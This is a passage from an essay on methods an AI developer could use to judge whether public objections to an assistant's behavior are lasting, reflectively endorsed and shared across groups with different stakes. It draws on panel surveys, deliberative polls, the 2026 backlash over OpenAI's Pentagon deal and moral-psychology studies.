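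In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, participants departed from their usual answer about 1 percent of the time in cases where nearly everyone agreed and 12 to 14 percent of the time in cases that divided the group. Only five people always gave the same answer when a case was repeated. In the divisive cases, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the explanation. They wavered most when their other choices implied that they ranked the two patients almost equally.

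Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed every attention check, and the results cover the 404 who completed at least three of the five planned sessions. In each session, held over a period of up to two weeks, participants judged 60 pairs of patients who differed in up to eight features, such as years of life they stood to gain, time on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In the easiest, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other, while in the hardest the features split four to four.

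On average, people changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult, and people who weighed many features were less consistent than people who relied on a few.

The researchers also examined whether people had changed how they decided. They fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models' predictions matched. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but random lapses alone would not produce it, because they would affect sessions one day apart as much as sessions ten days apart.

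Dividing people at the median on each measure gave four groups. The first group, of 147 people, was steady in both their answers and their way of deciding. The second, of 49, gave steady answers but changed their way of deciding more. Both groups tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. The third group, of 55, gave unsteady answers but kept weighing many features in much the same way. The remaining 153 people were unsteady on both measures. They shifted weight from one feature to another between sessions and answered faster than the third group, which suggests that they deliberated less.

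Keswani and colleagues distinguish moral change from noise. Moral change is a legitimate revision of someone's judgment, such as one that comes from reflection or experience. Noise comes from tiredness, wandering attention and other morally irrelevant causes. They think an AI system that learns from people's choices should follow moral change and ignore noise, but the two can look the same in the data. People who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to learn people's reasons.

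Their rates suggest roughly how much of the turnover in a panel could come from noise. If everyone has a 10 percent chance of giving the answer they don't usually give, about 180 people in 1,000 will switch answers between two interviews without changing their minds. At 6 percent the number is 113, and at 20 percent it is 320. Noise could therefore explain most or even all of the 260 changes in the table. It also makes objections look less persistent than they are. Correcting for a 10 percent error rate would raise the share of original objectors who still object from 63 to about 77 percent.

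A developer should not apply the kidney figures directly to complaints about an AI assistant, because the participants were judging hypothetical patients and the researchers expect bigger changes over longer periods. But it can measure the noise in its own panel by asking some members the same question twice within a few days in week 8, when there is no news to change anyone's mind. It should also ask people who changed sides why they did. Some may give a reason, such as "I found out I can switch it off." If someone is surprised to hear that she ever objected, her first answer was probably noise.

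### Lasting opinions and principled ones

All of this assumes that lasting opinions are more likely than others to rest on something deeper. Political scientists have mostly assumed this since Converse. Dias (2025) tested the assumption directly in a September working paper, *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, and found it only slightly true.

Dias used two panels, a German one with 21,243 participants that ran from 2017 to 2021 and a Dutch one with 1,321 that ran from 2013 to 2023. Both measured basic values, including concern for the welfare of others and the desire for safety, order and tradition. Dias called an opinion principled if it was on the side that earlier research links to the person's values. For example, someone who cares a lot about people unlike herself holds a principled opinion if she agrees that the Netherlands should make it easier to get asylum.

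Principled opinions lasted longer than unprincipled ones. In the Dutch panel, 84.4 percent of people with a principled opinion were on the same side of the issue at the next interview, compared with 70.7 percent of those with an unprincipled one. When Dias counted only identical answers in the German panel, the figures were 54.1 and 51.2 percent.

But agreement with one's party mattered much more. Among Germans whose opinion conflicted with their values, those who agreed with their party were 25.8 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side than those who didn't. Among Germans whose opinion fitted their values, the difference was 21.5 points. Having an opinion that fitted their values added 6.6 points for people who disagreed with their party and 2.3 for people who agreed with it. Party agreement also mattered more among the best-educated third, the third most interested in politics,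 and the third who cared most about the value in question.

Dias concludes that stable opinions come far more from imitating a party than from values. His data fit that conclusion but don't establish it. He defined a party's position as the majority view of its supporters, so people may agree with the party partly because they share friends, newspapers or economic interests with other supporters. He also concedes that people may have chosen their party because of values the surveys didn't measure. He adds that a principled person ought to change her opinion when circumstances change. For example, someone who values security may want more defense spending, then consider it sufficient once the government has raised it substantially.

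Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019), had already found a similar pattern in American and British panels. They grouped respondents by knowledge of which party or candidate stood on which side of each issue. On sets of four economic questions, people who placed the parties or candidates wrongly every time had very unstable views, with an average correlation of 0.34 between their scores in two interviews, compared with 0.82 for people who placed them correctly every time. Even among people who knew the positions, views on most issues were stable only if they matched their own party's. The paper estimates that only 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on a typical issue.

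Freeder and colleagues take no position on whether people adopt their party's views or choose a party because it shares theirs. Even people who disagreed with their party held stable views on abortion, marijuana and a few other issues that people can judge without knowing much about policy. Objections to an assistant that repeats confidences might be similar, because most people have known since childhood what it means to keep a secret, but this needs checking.

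Political parties usually have no position on the feature in the first week of a backlash, but they may take one within a month. People also take their lead from professional associations, favorite commentators and fan communities. Once a party or other group has taken a side, its members may keep objecting simply because the group does, just as partisans will follow a leader against a principle they themselves have stated. Persistence is stronger evidence of a considered norm when it occurs among people whose own group is silent or disagrees with them. Researchers running a panel can identify these people by asking in the first interview which groups and commentators they follow.

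### Objections that fade while the wrong remains

A developer can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing an objection because it faded. People may stop objecting because they have got used to something they had good reason to reject. Raunak Pillai, Lisa Fazio and Daniel Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, sent 607 Americans text messages with headlines about corporate wrongdoing. After 15 days, participants rated the wrongdoing they had read about repeatedly as less unethical than wrongdoing they were reading about for the first time, although they had learned nothing that excused the companies. Heavy coverage during a backlash could have the same effect, with the tenth story about the assistant causing less anger than the first.

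People who stop objecting to an AI behavior may have learned something relevant rather than lost moral sensitivity. For example, some users may have feared that the assistant would mention their medical problems in front of colleagues, then found over two months that it never did. Their change of mind deserves as much respect as their objection did. To distinguish learning from habituation, an interviewer can ask former objectors what they expected to happen and whether it did. The interviewer can also describe the behavior as if it came from a different company's assistant. If people who have stopped objecting to their own assistant still call the behavior wrong in an unfamiliar one, they have probably become used to it without revising their standard.

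Resigned people, unlike habituated ones, still think the behavior is wrong, but they have stopped saying so because they expect no one to listen. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper surveyed Americans about marketers who collect data on them. More than half agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little. A company that looked only at what these people did online would conclude that they were content to trade their data for its services.

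A survey can detect resignation by asking respondents separately whether the behavior is wrong and whether complaining would change anything. Someone who answers yes and then no still objects, and counts toward the floor of the decay curve even if she hasn't posted for months. If the developer ignores a complaint for long enough, people will complain less, and the developer may then cite the decline as evidence that nobody minded.

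### News Feed in 2006 and the Pentagon deal in 2026

The reaction to Facebook's News Feed is the standard example of an outcry that passed. In September 2006 Facebook, which then had roughly ten million users, began showing people a running list of what their friends had recently done on the site, such as adding photos or ending a relationship. Friends could already see most of this by visiting each other's pages, but the feed showed it to them unasked. Within days, hundreds of thousands of users joined a protest group on Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, apologized that week and added privacy controls, but he kept the feed. The protest died down, and the feed became the main part of the site.

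The attention curve fits several explanations equally well. Technology companies often take it as proof that users complain about anything new and then come to love it. But the new controls may have satisfied some users, some may have found that the embarrassment they feared never came, and others may have given up. A little over a year later, Facebook introduced Beacon, which told people's friends what they had bought on other websites, and faced another outcry over information reaching people's friends without their consent. It soon made the program opt-in and later shut it down. The similar complaint suggests that at least some users still held the same standard but had stopped applying it to the feed.

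The backlash against OpenAI's 2026 deal with the Pentagon left a more detailed record. People objected to the uses OpenAI permitted, not to anything ChatGPT had said, so the case is useful here only for what it shows about how public attention changes over time. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts* (Singh, 2026), OpenAI finalized its own agreement late on Friday, February 27, allowing the Pentagon to use its models in classified systems. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the value of the contract at up to $200 million.

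The figure in the headlines comes from *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), published by the market research firm Sensor Tower. Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app 295 percent more often on Saturday, February 28, than on the day before. From then until March 3, daily uninstalls averaged 200 percent more than in the previous 30 days, and the average was still rising. One-star reviews passed 5,000 on March 2 alone. But Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls, and the number of Americans using the app each day was only 2 percent lower than a week earlier. If few people normally uninstall an app this large, uninstalls can quadruple without reducing its number of users by much.

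Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports further Sensor Tower data, taken from The Verge, for the following months. Uninstalls were 413 percent higher in March than in March 2025, and 132 percent higher in April than in April 2025. These year-over-year figures can't be compared with the 295 percent, which measures a change from one day to the next. Together they show uninstalls falling from about five times the previous year's level to a little over twice that level. Some of April's excess may be ordinary, because an app that has gained many users in a year will also lose more of them. Two monthly figures are too few to estimate the level at which uninstalls would settle.

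By June the evidence was mixed. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that no app had reached a billion monthly users so quickly, but Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reports that ChatGPT was losing market share to Google's Gemini. Neither figure is strong evidence about the objection. Most of the billion users live outside the United States, and many may never have heard of the deal. People who moved to Gemini may simply have preferred it.

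The uninstalls are also hard to interpret because a person can delete an app only once unless she reinstalls it. When everyone willing to leave has left, uninstalls return to normal even if they are all as angry as they were on the first day. Membership in a protest group has the opposite bias, staying high after people have stopped caring because they rarely bother to leave.

OpenAI also changed the deal people were objecting to. Geo News' *OpenAI backtracks on Pentagon deal after user revolt, admits move was 'sloppy'* reports that chief executive Sam Altman announced amendments that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and required a further contract change before intelligence agencies could use the technology. Some users may have stopped leaving because the amendments gave them much of what they wanted. Others may have left for reasons unrelated to the deal. The News International's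 *ChatGPT or 'QuitGPT'?* (2026) reports that a boycott had begun in early February over political donations by OpenAI's president and the US immigration enforcement agency's use of OpenAI's technology.

A panel survey could have separated these explanations by interviewing a random sample of ChatGPT's American users, including those who had left, in the first week of March and again in May. Both interviews would have asked whether an AI company may let a government use its models for mass surveillance. A woman who deleted the app on February 28 and still thought in May that this would be wrong would count as a persistent objector, but the April uninstalls and the June user total do not include her.

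## Endorsement on reflection

A woman who deleted ChatGPT in February and still objected to the Pentagon deal in May might have read only people who agreed with her in between, as some of Druckman's participants did. To find out whether she would still object if she knew more, someone has to give her more information and then ask her again.

Researchers measure reflective endorsement by asking people whether a behavior is wrong, giving them a stand-in for reflection, such as a briefing or a discussion, and then asking again. The most useful result is the share of the original objectors who still object. The number of others who have started to object is also useful, because people sometimes think about a behavior properly for the first time and decide it is worse than they supposed.

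### Why the comparison needs a control group

The kidney studies showed that some people change their answers between two interviews even if nobody tells them anything. The developer therefore also needs a control group that answers the question twice without the treatment in between.

Suppose the developer asks 2,000 users about the assistant that brings up old conversations, and 29 percent object, as in the invented survey. The developer randomly divides them into two groups of 1,000, each with 290 objectors. A few days later, it asks both groups the same question again, but first tells the second group about the drawbacks of changing the feature.

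| Group | Object at first | Still object | Newly object | Object at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 290 | 220 | 60 | 280 |
| Told the costs | 290 | 174 | 50 | 224 |

Of the objectors who learned about the downsides, 40 percent dropped their objection. But so did 24 percent of the objectors in the control group, so learning about the downsides accounts for only about 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points. Without a control group, the developer would have attributed all 40 points to that information.

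The same correction applies to the overall share who object. It fell by 6.6 points among people who learned the costs and by 1 point in the control group, so the net change is −5.6 points. Statisticians call this calculation a difference in differences.

Control groups matter even more when the raw change is large. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a December 2024 workshop on AI regulation held by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project. At the workshop, 53.1 percent of participants changed their stance on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data. Some of them surely learned something, but others would have answered differently the next day anyway, and we can't tell how many from a single group's answers.

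### Facts, costs, arguments, time and discussion

The simplest treatment is to correct a mistake. Suppose many objectors believe the assistant might mention one user's divorce to another user. An interviewer tells half of them that it only brings up what the same person told it, then asks everyone what the assistant does and whether that is wrong. If fewer people object in the corrected half, part of the objection rested on the mistake. If more object, the truth is worse than they had assumed. This might happen if they learned that the assistant also remembers conversations they thought they had deleted.

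The interviewer has to ask people what the assistant does because they won't revise an objection because of a correction they don't believe, and many will distrust a correction from the developer. People may also accept a correction and keep their opinion. In experiments during the 2016 US presidential campaign, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but hardly changed how they felt about him. If people still object after accepting a correction, their objection has some other basis, which could be a standard or a general dislike of the company.

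President Clinton's 1993 health plan is the classic example of how stating the costs affects support. Yankelovich analyzed 17 polls in which support for the plan averaged 71 percent. When interviewers pressed people on how firm their support was, and they began to realize that the plan had costs and inconveniences, support fell to 34 percent, so more than half of the apparent supporters had not yet considered these drawbacks.

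The 34 percent is not necessarily the plan's true support. Yankelovich gave the figures in a talk, without the exact questions or a control group, and he mentioned only the drawbacks of the plan. If interviewers had also reminded people of the drawbacks of having no plan, support might have fallen less. A fair question about the assistant should therefore state the costs on both sides:

"If assistants had to ask before bringing up an old conversation, they would ask you a few times a week and sometimes make you repeat yourself. If they didn't have to ask, they might bring up something private when you weren't expecting it. Is it wrong for an assistant to bring up an old conversation without asking? Should assistants have to ask first, even with the extra requests and repetition?"

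This version has two questions because objecting to a behavior differs from supporting a health plan. People who support a plan are also agreeing to its costs, but the inconvenience of permission requests doesn't make it right to repeat a confidence. Someone may therefore say that the behavior is wrong and also that she wouldn't want the requests. She is rejecting the remedy, not her moral judgment, so the developer might look for a less inconvenient one. If people stop calling the behavior wrong as soon as they hear about the requests, they were probably expressing irritation. If more people want the rule after hearing about the requests, they had probably expected it to be more inconvenient.

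The drawbacks described to respondents must be realistic, because a developer could eliminate almost any objection by claiming that the remedy would add $20 a month to the subscription. The developer should have someone outside the company check the estimate. It can also tell some respondents that the requests would come a few times a week and others a few times a day, to see how quickly support falls as the requests become more frequent.

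Giving people the best opposing argument tests whether they had already considered it. For the assistant, the argument might be that people with failing memories depend on reminders they would never think to ask for. People who like the feature should choose the argument, since they know best why they like it. A comparison group hears an equally long but empty statement, such as that technology changes quickly and opinions differ. If both groups drop the objection equally often, they are probably giving way to an interviewer who seems to want another answer. If only the real argument makes people object less, it has given them a reason they hadn't weighed. People may also object more after hearing the argument, because defending a view can make them more confident in it or because the best argument for the feature is weak.

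A delay changes only how much time people have to think. The interviewer describes the behavior to everyone, but half answer at once and the rest answer the next day. If fewer people object the next day, some of the immediate objections were momentary annoyance, much as users may think less of a flattering answer a day after rating it highly. If more object, people found further reasons after thinking about it. A one-day delay can't replace the persistence test, because the news coverage is still going on.

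Moderated discussion combines all these treatments. Its best-known form is the deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it as a way to reveal what a representative sample of the public would think about an issue with time and resources to consider it. Participants answer a questionnaire, read a briefing with arguments on both sides, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts, and answer the questionnaire again. Yankelovich recommended similar discussions, in which people set aside their status, postpone decisions and hear the strongest case for every option. But he thought organizers of deliberation expected too much rationality.

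If a deliberative poll surveys participants only at the start and end, its organizers can see whether support for an objection changed, but not which part of the process changed it. Adding a survey in the middle can help show this. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses data from a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The poll's organizers surveyed participants before they had any information, after they had studied the materials, and again after a three-day session, so researchers can compare participants' views after studying with their views after talking to each other.

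### Deliberative polls on chatbots and agents

The most detailed results on how AI systems should behave come from a forum that Meta held with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States filled in two questionnaires and deliberated over a weekend, while 1,108 others only filled in the questionnaires. Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

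One proposal closely matches the assistant's memory. It would allow chatbots to use people's past conversations to "offer the best user experience" even without informing them. The average ratings were:

| Country | Participants, before and after | Control group, before and after | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08, 4.02 | 5.75, 5.85 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14, 3.23 | 4.43, 3.98 | −0.46 |
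| Spain | 5.04, 4.34 | 5.07, 4.85 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11, 4.15 | 5.14, 4.77 | −0.60 |

Participants became more opposed to the proposal in all four countries, and the net change was statistically significant everywhere except Germany. In the United States, the share opposed rose from 35.7 to 51.8 percent. In Brazil and the United States, opinion shifted more on this proposal, relative to the control group, than on any other. If a backlash had already been under way over a chatbot that secretly used old conversations, these results would suggest that people object more after thinking about it.

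By the end of the forum, between 78 and 88 percent of participants in each country also favored letting chatbots use past conversations if users know about it and can see and delete their history. Most people accepted chatbots remembering conversations, but not secretly. An ordinary poll taken during a backlash over memory could easily miss this distinction.

On another question, participants kept a standard but gave up the strictest version of it. Before the forum, 33.6 percent of the Americans thought a chatbot should tell users every time it answers that they are talking to a bot. Afterwards 19 percent did, and more preferred periodic reminders or a single notice at registration. In every country, though, 5 percent or fewer thought after the forum that users didn't need to be told at all.

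The control group changes how some results should be read. Germans who deliberated lowered their rating of chatbots made as humanlike as possible without the user's knowledge by 0.69 points, a highly significant change. But the German control group lowered theirs by 0.50 points without deliberating, perhaps because the first questionnaire had set them thinking. The difference of −0.19 could easily be chance. The Germans disliked the idea at both interviews, so the forum is still evidence that they endorse the objection on reflection, though it doesn't show that deliberation strengthened the objection.

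Chang and colleagues also regard opinions that stayed the same as considered judgments, because participants kept them after hearing the arguments against. But their report gives only averages and percentages for each country, so it can't show how many individual objectors kept their objection.

The control group was also imperfect. Both groups had said they were interested in attending, which made the control group more comparable to the participants than ordinary survey respondents would have been. But only 39 percent of the people invited took part, while 74 percent of the control group completed the second questionnaire. People who gave up a weekend may be more open to argument than people who filled in another form. In Germany, the two groups already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event. With 36 proposals in four countries, about 7 of the 144 comparisons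 would look significant by chance. The report found 30, which means many of the shifts are real, but the weaker ones deserve caution.

Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024, this time on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports around 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of around 1,000. After deliberating, fewer participants agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive. But they still wanted users to choose actively whether an agent remembers their behavior, rather than rely on a default setting or be asked only once. Reflection might therefore weaken a general complaint about intrusive agents but not a demand for control over memory.

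In November 2025, the lab ran a forum on agents with several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India took part. They favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became open to those with safeguards such as requiring the user's approval before finalizing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither summary gives before-and-after figures, so both are weaker evidence about this marker than the 2023 results. The lab has announced a 2026 forum with more companies, but its page for a July 2026 symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, still listed only the 2025 forum.

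### People who can't say why they object

Reflection usually involves asking people for their reasons, and many people can't give good ones. In a study from 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues told 30 students about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. Most students condemned them. An interviewer then challenged each reason they gave, for example by reminding students who mentioned birth defects that the pair had used contraception. Many students gave up one reason after another but kept their judgment, and some admitted they couldn't explain it. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He took it as evidence that intuition produces most moral judgments and that people find reasons for them afterwards.

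Haidt's result is a problem for the opposing-argument test. An objection might pass the test because people weighed the argument and rejected it, or because no argument could have changed their minds. A developer could also use the result to dismiss any objector who says only that the assistant "just shouldn't" bring up her divorce.

Researchers dispute whether Haidt's students lacked reasons. Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the story in 2015 and found that many participants did not believe the siblings' actions were harmless, despite the experimenter's assurances. These participants had a good reason to condemn the siblings, but the experimenter had ruled it out. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson similarly argued that one can criticize the siblings for recklessly risking their relationship, even though they came to no harm. Cillian McHugh and colleagues later defended Haidt. In their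 studies, many people endorsed a reason when they saw it on a list but couldn't state it themselves or didn't apply it consistently, which suggests that it wasn't the basis for their judgment.

Dumbfounded people's judgments may still follow a standard, just as most people speak their first language correctly without being able to state its grammar. To find out whether an objector has such a standard, an interviewer can change the case and ask whether she would mind if the assistant asked first, if it mentioned her old recipes instead of her divorce, or if a human secretary did the same thing. Someone who objects whenever the subject is private and nobody asked her permission has a standard, even if she never mentions privacy or consent. The interviewer should also ask whether she believes what the description claims about the risks. Royzman's participants would have looked irrational if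 nobody had asked them this.

Asking people for reasons can distort their answers. Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home, but first asked some of them to explain why they liked or disliked each one. Those students tended to choose differently from the others and were less satisfied a few weeks later. They seem to have relied on whatever was easy to put into words. Liking a poster isn't a moral judgment, but the result is a reason to ask for people's second answer before asking them to explain it.

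### Influence from the group and the organizer

Deliberating with other people brings pressures that have little to do with the quality of the arguments. In 2002 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a "law of group polarization". When members of a group already lean one way, discussion usually moves them further that way. They mostly hear arguments for the side they already favor, and they adjust their views to keep the others' good opinion. In 2005, Sunstein and colleagues had residents of liberal Boulder, Colorado, and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in separate groups. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Views within each group also became more alike.

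A discussion among people who signed a petition against the assistant's memory would therefore probably strengthen their objection whether or not it was justified. Fishkin replies that a deliberative poll removes the conditions for polarization by mixing people at random, having a moderator draw out the quiet ones, and giving everyone a balanced briefing. The 2023 results give this some support. On average, the Brazilian, Spanish and American participants began slightly in favor of the secret use of past conversations and ended opposed to it, whereas polarization would have made them more favorable. The German participants began opposed and became more so, which is consistent with polarization. These are national averages, though, and polarization happens within small groups, so the comparison is only a rough check.

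Participants may also give the answers they think the organizer wants. This seems to be a small problem in online surveys. Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson reported in 2019 that telling people what an experiment was meant to find hardly changed their answers, even when the researchers paid them to comply. The effect could be larger when participants spend a weekend as the organizer's guests. In Spain, the share of forum participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 65.8 to 74.6 percent, which might reflect what they learned or goodwill toward a pleasant event. But politeness is a poor explanation for their growing opposition to the secret use of conversations, since an AI company is unlikely to have wanted that answer.

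Whoever writes the briefing can influence the results more than participants' wish to please their host, because the writer decides which facts are relevant, which drawbacks to estimate, and which options people can choose from. At Meta's forum, an advisory committee vetted the briefing, and participants saw arguments for and against each proposal. Still, all three proposals on past conversations mentioned the benefit, the "best user experience", and none mentioned a specific harm. This favorable wording makes the opposition to secret use more convincing and the large majorities for the other two proposals less so.

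A developer can ask its critics and its defenders to each write half of the briefing, or give two random groups briefings by different authors and compare the results. It could also let someone else do the organizing. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) goes further and calls for a citizens' assembly on AI that is independent of both the leading companies and national governments.

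Using AI to run the discussion could also influence people's opinions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants either reflected with an AI before a group discussion, did a static exercise, or were in a control group. Between the first and last surveys, the three groups' opinions moved by almost the same amount on average (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points), and in much the same direction. The researchers conclude that their AI did not systematically steer people. That is reassuring about their system, but an assistant that asks users to reflect on its own developer's product has a conflict of interest that theirs did not. A developer should test its moderator the same way, against groups with a human moderator or none.

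Replacing the participants with AI would be worse. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* describes 498 AI agents per model, built from the survey records of people in the Korean reactor poll. The agents read both sides' arguments and debated, but they reproduced neither the opinions the real panel started with nor how those opinions changed. Even when an agent speaks for a living person, she may not recognize her own views in what it says. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes a questionnaire in which people report whether the agent representing them said anything they wouldn't say. A developer using such agents should at least ask the same question.

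### Different ways of reflecting

Even if a developer avoids all these biases, people may reach different conclusions depending on how they reflect, with no neutral way to decide which conclusion is theirs. The philosopher Connie Rosati raised this problem in 1995 against the theory that what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed. Rosati pointed out that people have to learn things in some order, and that what they learn early affects how they respond to what they learn later. Two fully informed versions of the same person could therefore want different things. In Druckman's study, order mattered even with much less information.

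The problem is greater for a whole public. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that a deliberative poll captures the will of a hypothetical public that is better informed than the real one and can choose only from options the organizers have set. In their view, no collective will exists independently of the procedures for finding it. They compare the results to a compass that helps people find a direction, rather than a fixed point on a map. Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, takes a similar approach to judgments about streets in Montréal. Residents rated pictures individually, discussed them, and then agreed on a group rating. He treats the individual and group ratings as different kinds of evidence and doesn't assume that the group rating corrects the individual ones.

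The best reply is to use several procedures and see which objections survive them all. If an objection survives a correction of the facts, a statement of the trade-offs, a day's delay and a discussion with people who disagree, its survival is hard to attribute to a quirk of any one procedure. Suppose a passing irritation has an even chance of surviving each procedure. If the procedures fail independently, it has a one in sixteen chance of surviving all four. If the same person wrote the material for all of them, they will tend to fail together, and the chance could be close to one in two. Varying the authors, formats and order of presentation is therefore worth more than repeating the same procedure.

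This reply doesn't fully answer Rosati, because every procedure anyone can run may share some bias that nobody has noticed. But a developer has to decide what to do with its assistant, and it can do so without a unique correct procedure if the ones it uses agree. When they disagree, the developer can still learn from the pattern. If people still object after learning the facts and waiting, but few want the remedy once they know its drawbacks, then people think the behavior is wrong but not wrong enough to accept those drawbacks.

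### When an angry person judges better

Most of these treatments also calm people, which their designers, like Rawls, usually count as an advantage. "The Aptness of Anger" (2018), by the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, gives a reason to doubt that calm always helps. Critics often tell victims of injustice that their anger is counterproductive because it alienates potential allies or provokes retaliation. Srinivasan replies that anger can be apt even when it makes things worse. It is apt when it is a proportionate response to a real moral violation, just as admiration is apt when its object deserves it.

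She also distinguishes anger from disappointment. A disappointed person thinks things are not as she wanted, while an angry person thinks somebody has done something they shouldn't have. By this account, anger at an AI system may be a sign that people are applying a standard, whereas disappointment suggests a preference. Someone who feels the anger that a wrong deserves also appreciates something about it that a calm observer who knows the same facts may miss. If a user is furious because an assistant told her employer about her illness, waiting until she is calm may remove part of her understanding of what it did.

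On Srinivasan's argument, anger is apt only if the violation happened, so correcting the facts remains a fair test. Anger can also spill over from another source. In an experiment published in 1998, Jennifer Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock made people angry with a film clip of a bully beating a teenager. The participants then became more punitive toward defendants in unrelated accident cases, but less so if they expected to have to justify their judgments to someone. Calming down corrects this spillover, but not anger at what the assistant really did, because that anger was not a mistake.

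A developer can interview people while they are angry and again once they have calmed down. The first interview should establish exactly what the assistant did wrong and to whom. The second should establish whether they still think it was wrong and whether they think they were right to be angry. Someone who answers yes to both has endorsed their objection on reflection, even if they can no longer describe it as vividly as before.

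## Agreement across groups with differing stakes

A person can hold an objection for months, even after hearing every counterargument, mainly because it suits her. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator has a motive to believe that training it on other people's pictures is theft, while a publisher that saves money with it has a motive to believe the training is fair. Both may be sincere, and time and reflection don't reliably remove the bias, because people are good at finding reasons for conclusions that favor them.

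An experiment published in 1995 by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues shows that knowing which side they are on biases how people read evidence. Pairs of participants read the same file on a traffic accident lawsuit and bargained over a settlement, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. When they learned their roles before reading the file, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned them afterwards.

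The third marker is whether people who gain from a behavior object to it about as readily as those who lose from it. A developer looks for bridging agreement, meaning agreement within each of several opposed groups, not just a high average over everyone.

Self-interest often affects opinions less than expected, which limits how much agreement across groups with differing stakes can show. From the late 1970s on, the political psychologist David Sears and colleagues found that Americans' personal stakes in policies such as school busing only weakly predicted their views. The exceptions tend to involve large and obvious stakes. Donald Green and Ann Elizabeth Gerken reported in 1989 that Californian smokers opposed smoking restrictions and cigarette taxes much more than non-smokers did. An objection from people who benefit from an AI's behavior is therefore most informative when they know they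 benefit and would miss what they would lose.

### Sorting people by their stakes

For the assistant that brings up old conversations, a developer would need at least four stakes groups:

- People the behavior harms include users whose private affairs came up at a bad moment. They also include people those users had talked about, who may never have used the assistant themselves.
- People who benefit from it include users with failing memories who depend on its reminders.
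- People who would bear the cost of a change include everyone who would have to answer permission requests, even if they never cared about the memory.
- Uninvolved people don't use the assistant and, as far as they know, nobody tells it about them.

The second and third groups overlap here, but they don't always. When an image generator makes sexualized pictures of real people, as xAI's chatbot Grok did before a backlash discussed later, the people who want the pictures benefit. A strict filter would also inconvenience a swimwear designer whose harmless requests it blocked.

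The developer should group people by what happened to them, not by how they feel about it. Someone who tells an interviewer that the assistant harmed her has already partly objected, so a "harmed" group formed from such answers will object almost by definition. It is better to ask users whether the assistant ever brought up an old conversation while someone else could see the screen, or to check the account records of those who consent. A person with more than one stake can go in the group where she has the most to gain or lose.

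Pollsters usually break down results by age, gender and party because they already have that information. Sexual deepfakes, or fake sexual images of real people, show why this may not be enough. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a survey of 1,403 British adults in which women were significantly more likely than men to fear becoming a target. But *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) cites a survey in which 1.2 percent of respondents said someone had made such images of them, with men reporting this more often than women. Victims may not know that the images exist, and a 2019 study described in the safety report found that all the content on the five most popular deepfake pornography sites targeted women. Whatever the true ratio of male to female victims, a poll comparing men with women mostly compares people who have not been victims.

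Demographic groups can give some indication of people's stakes in AI. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, cites research showing that transgender, non-binary and disabled Americans view AI much more negatively than members of dominant groups do. Political party is a weaker guide, since people often follow their party regardless of what they personally stand to gain.

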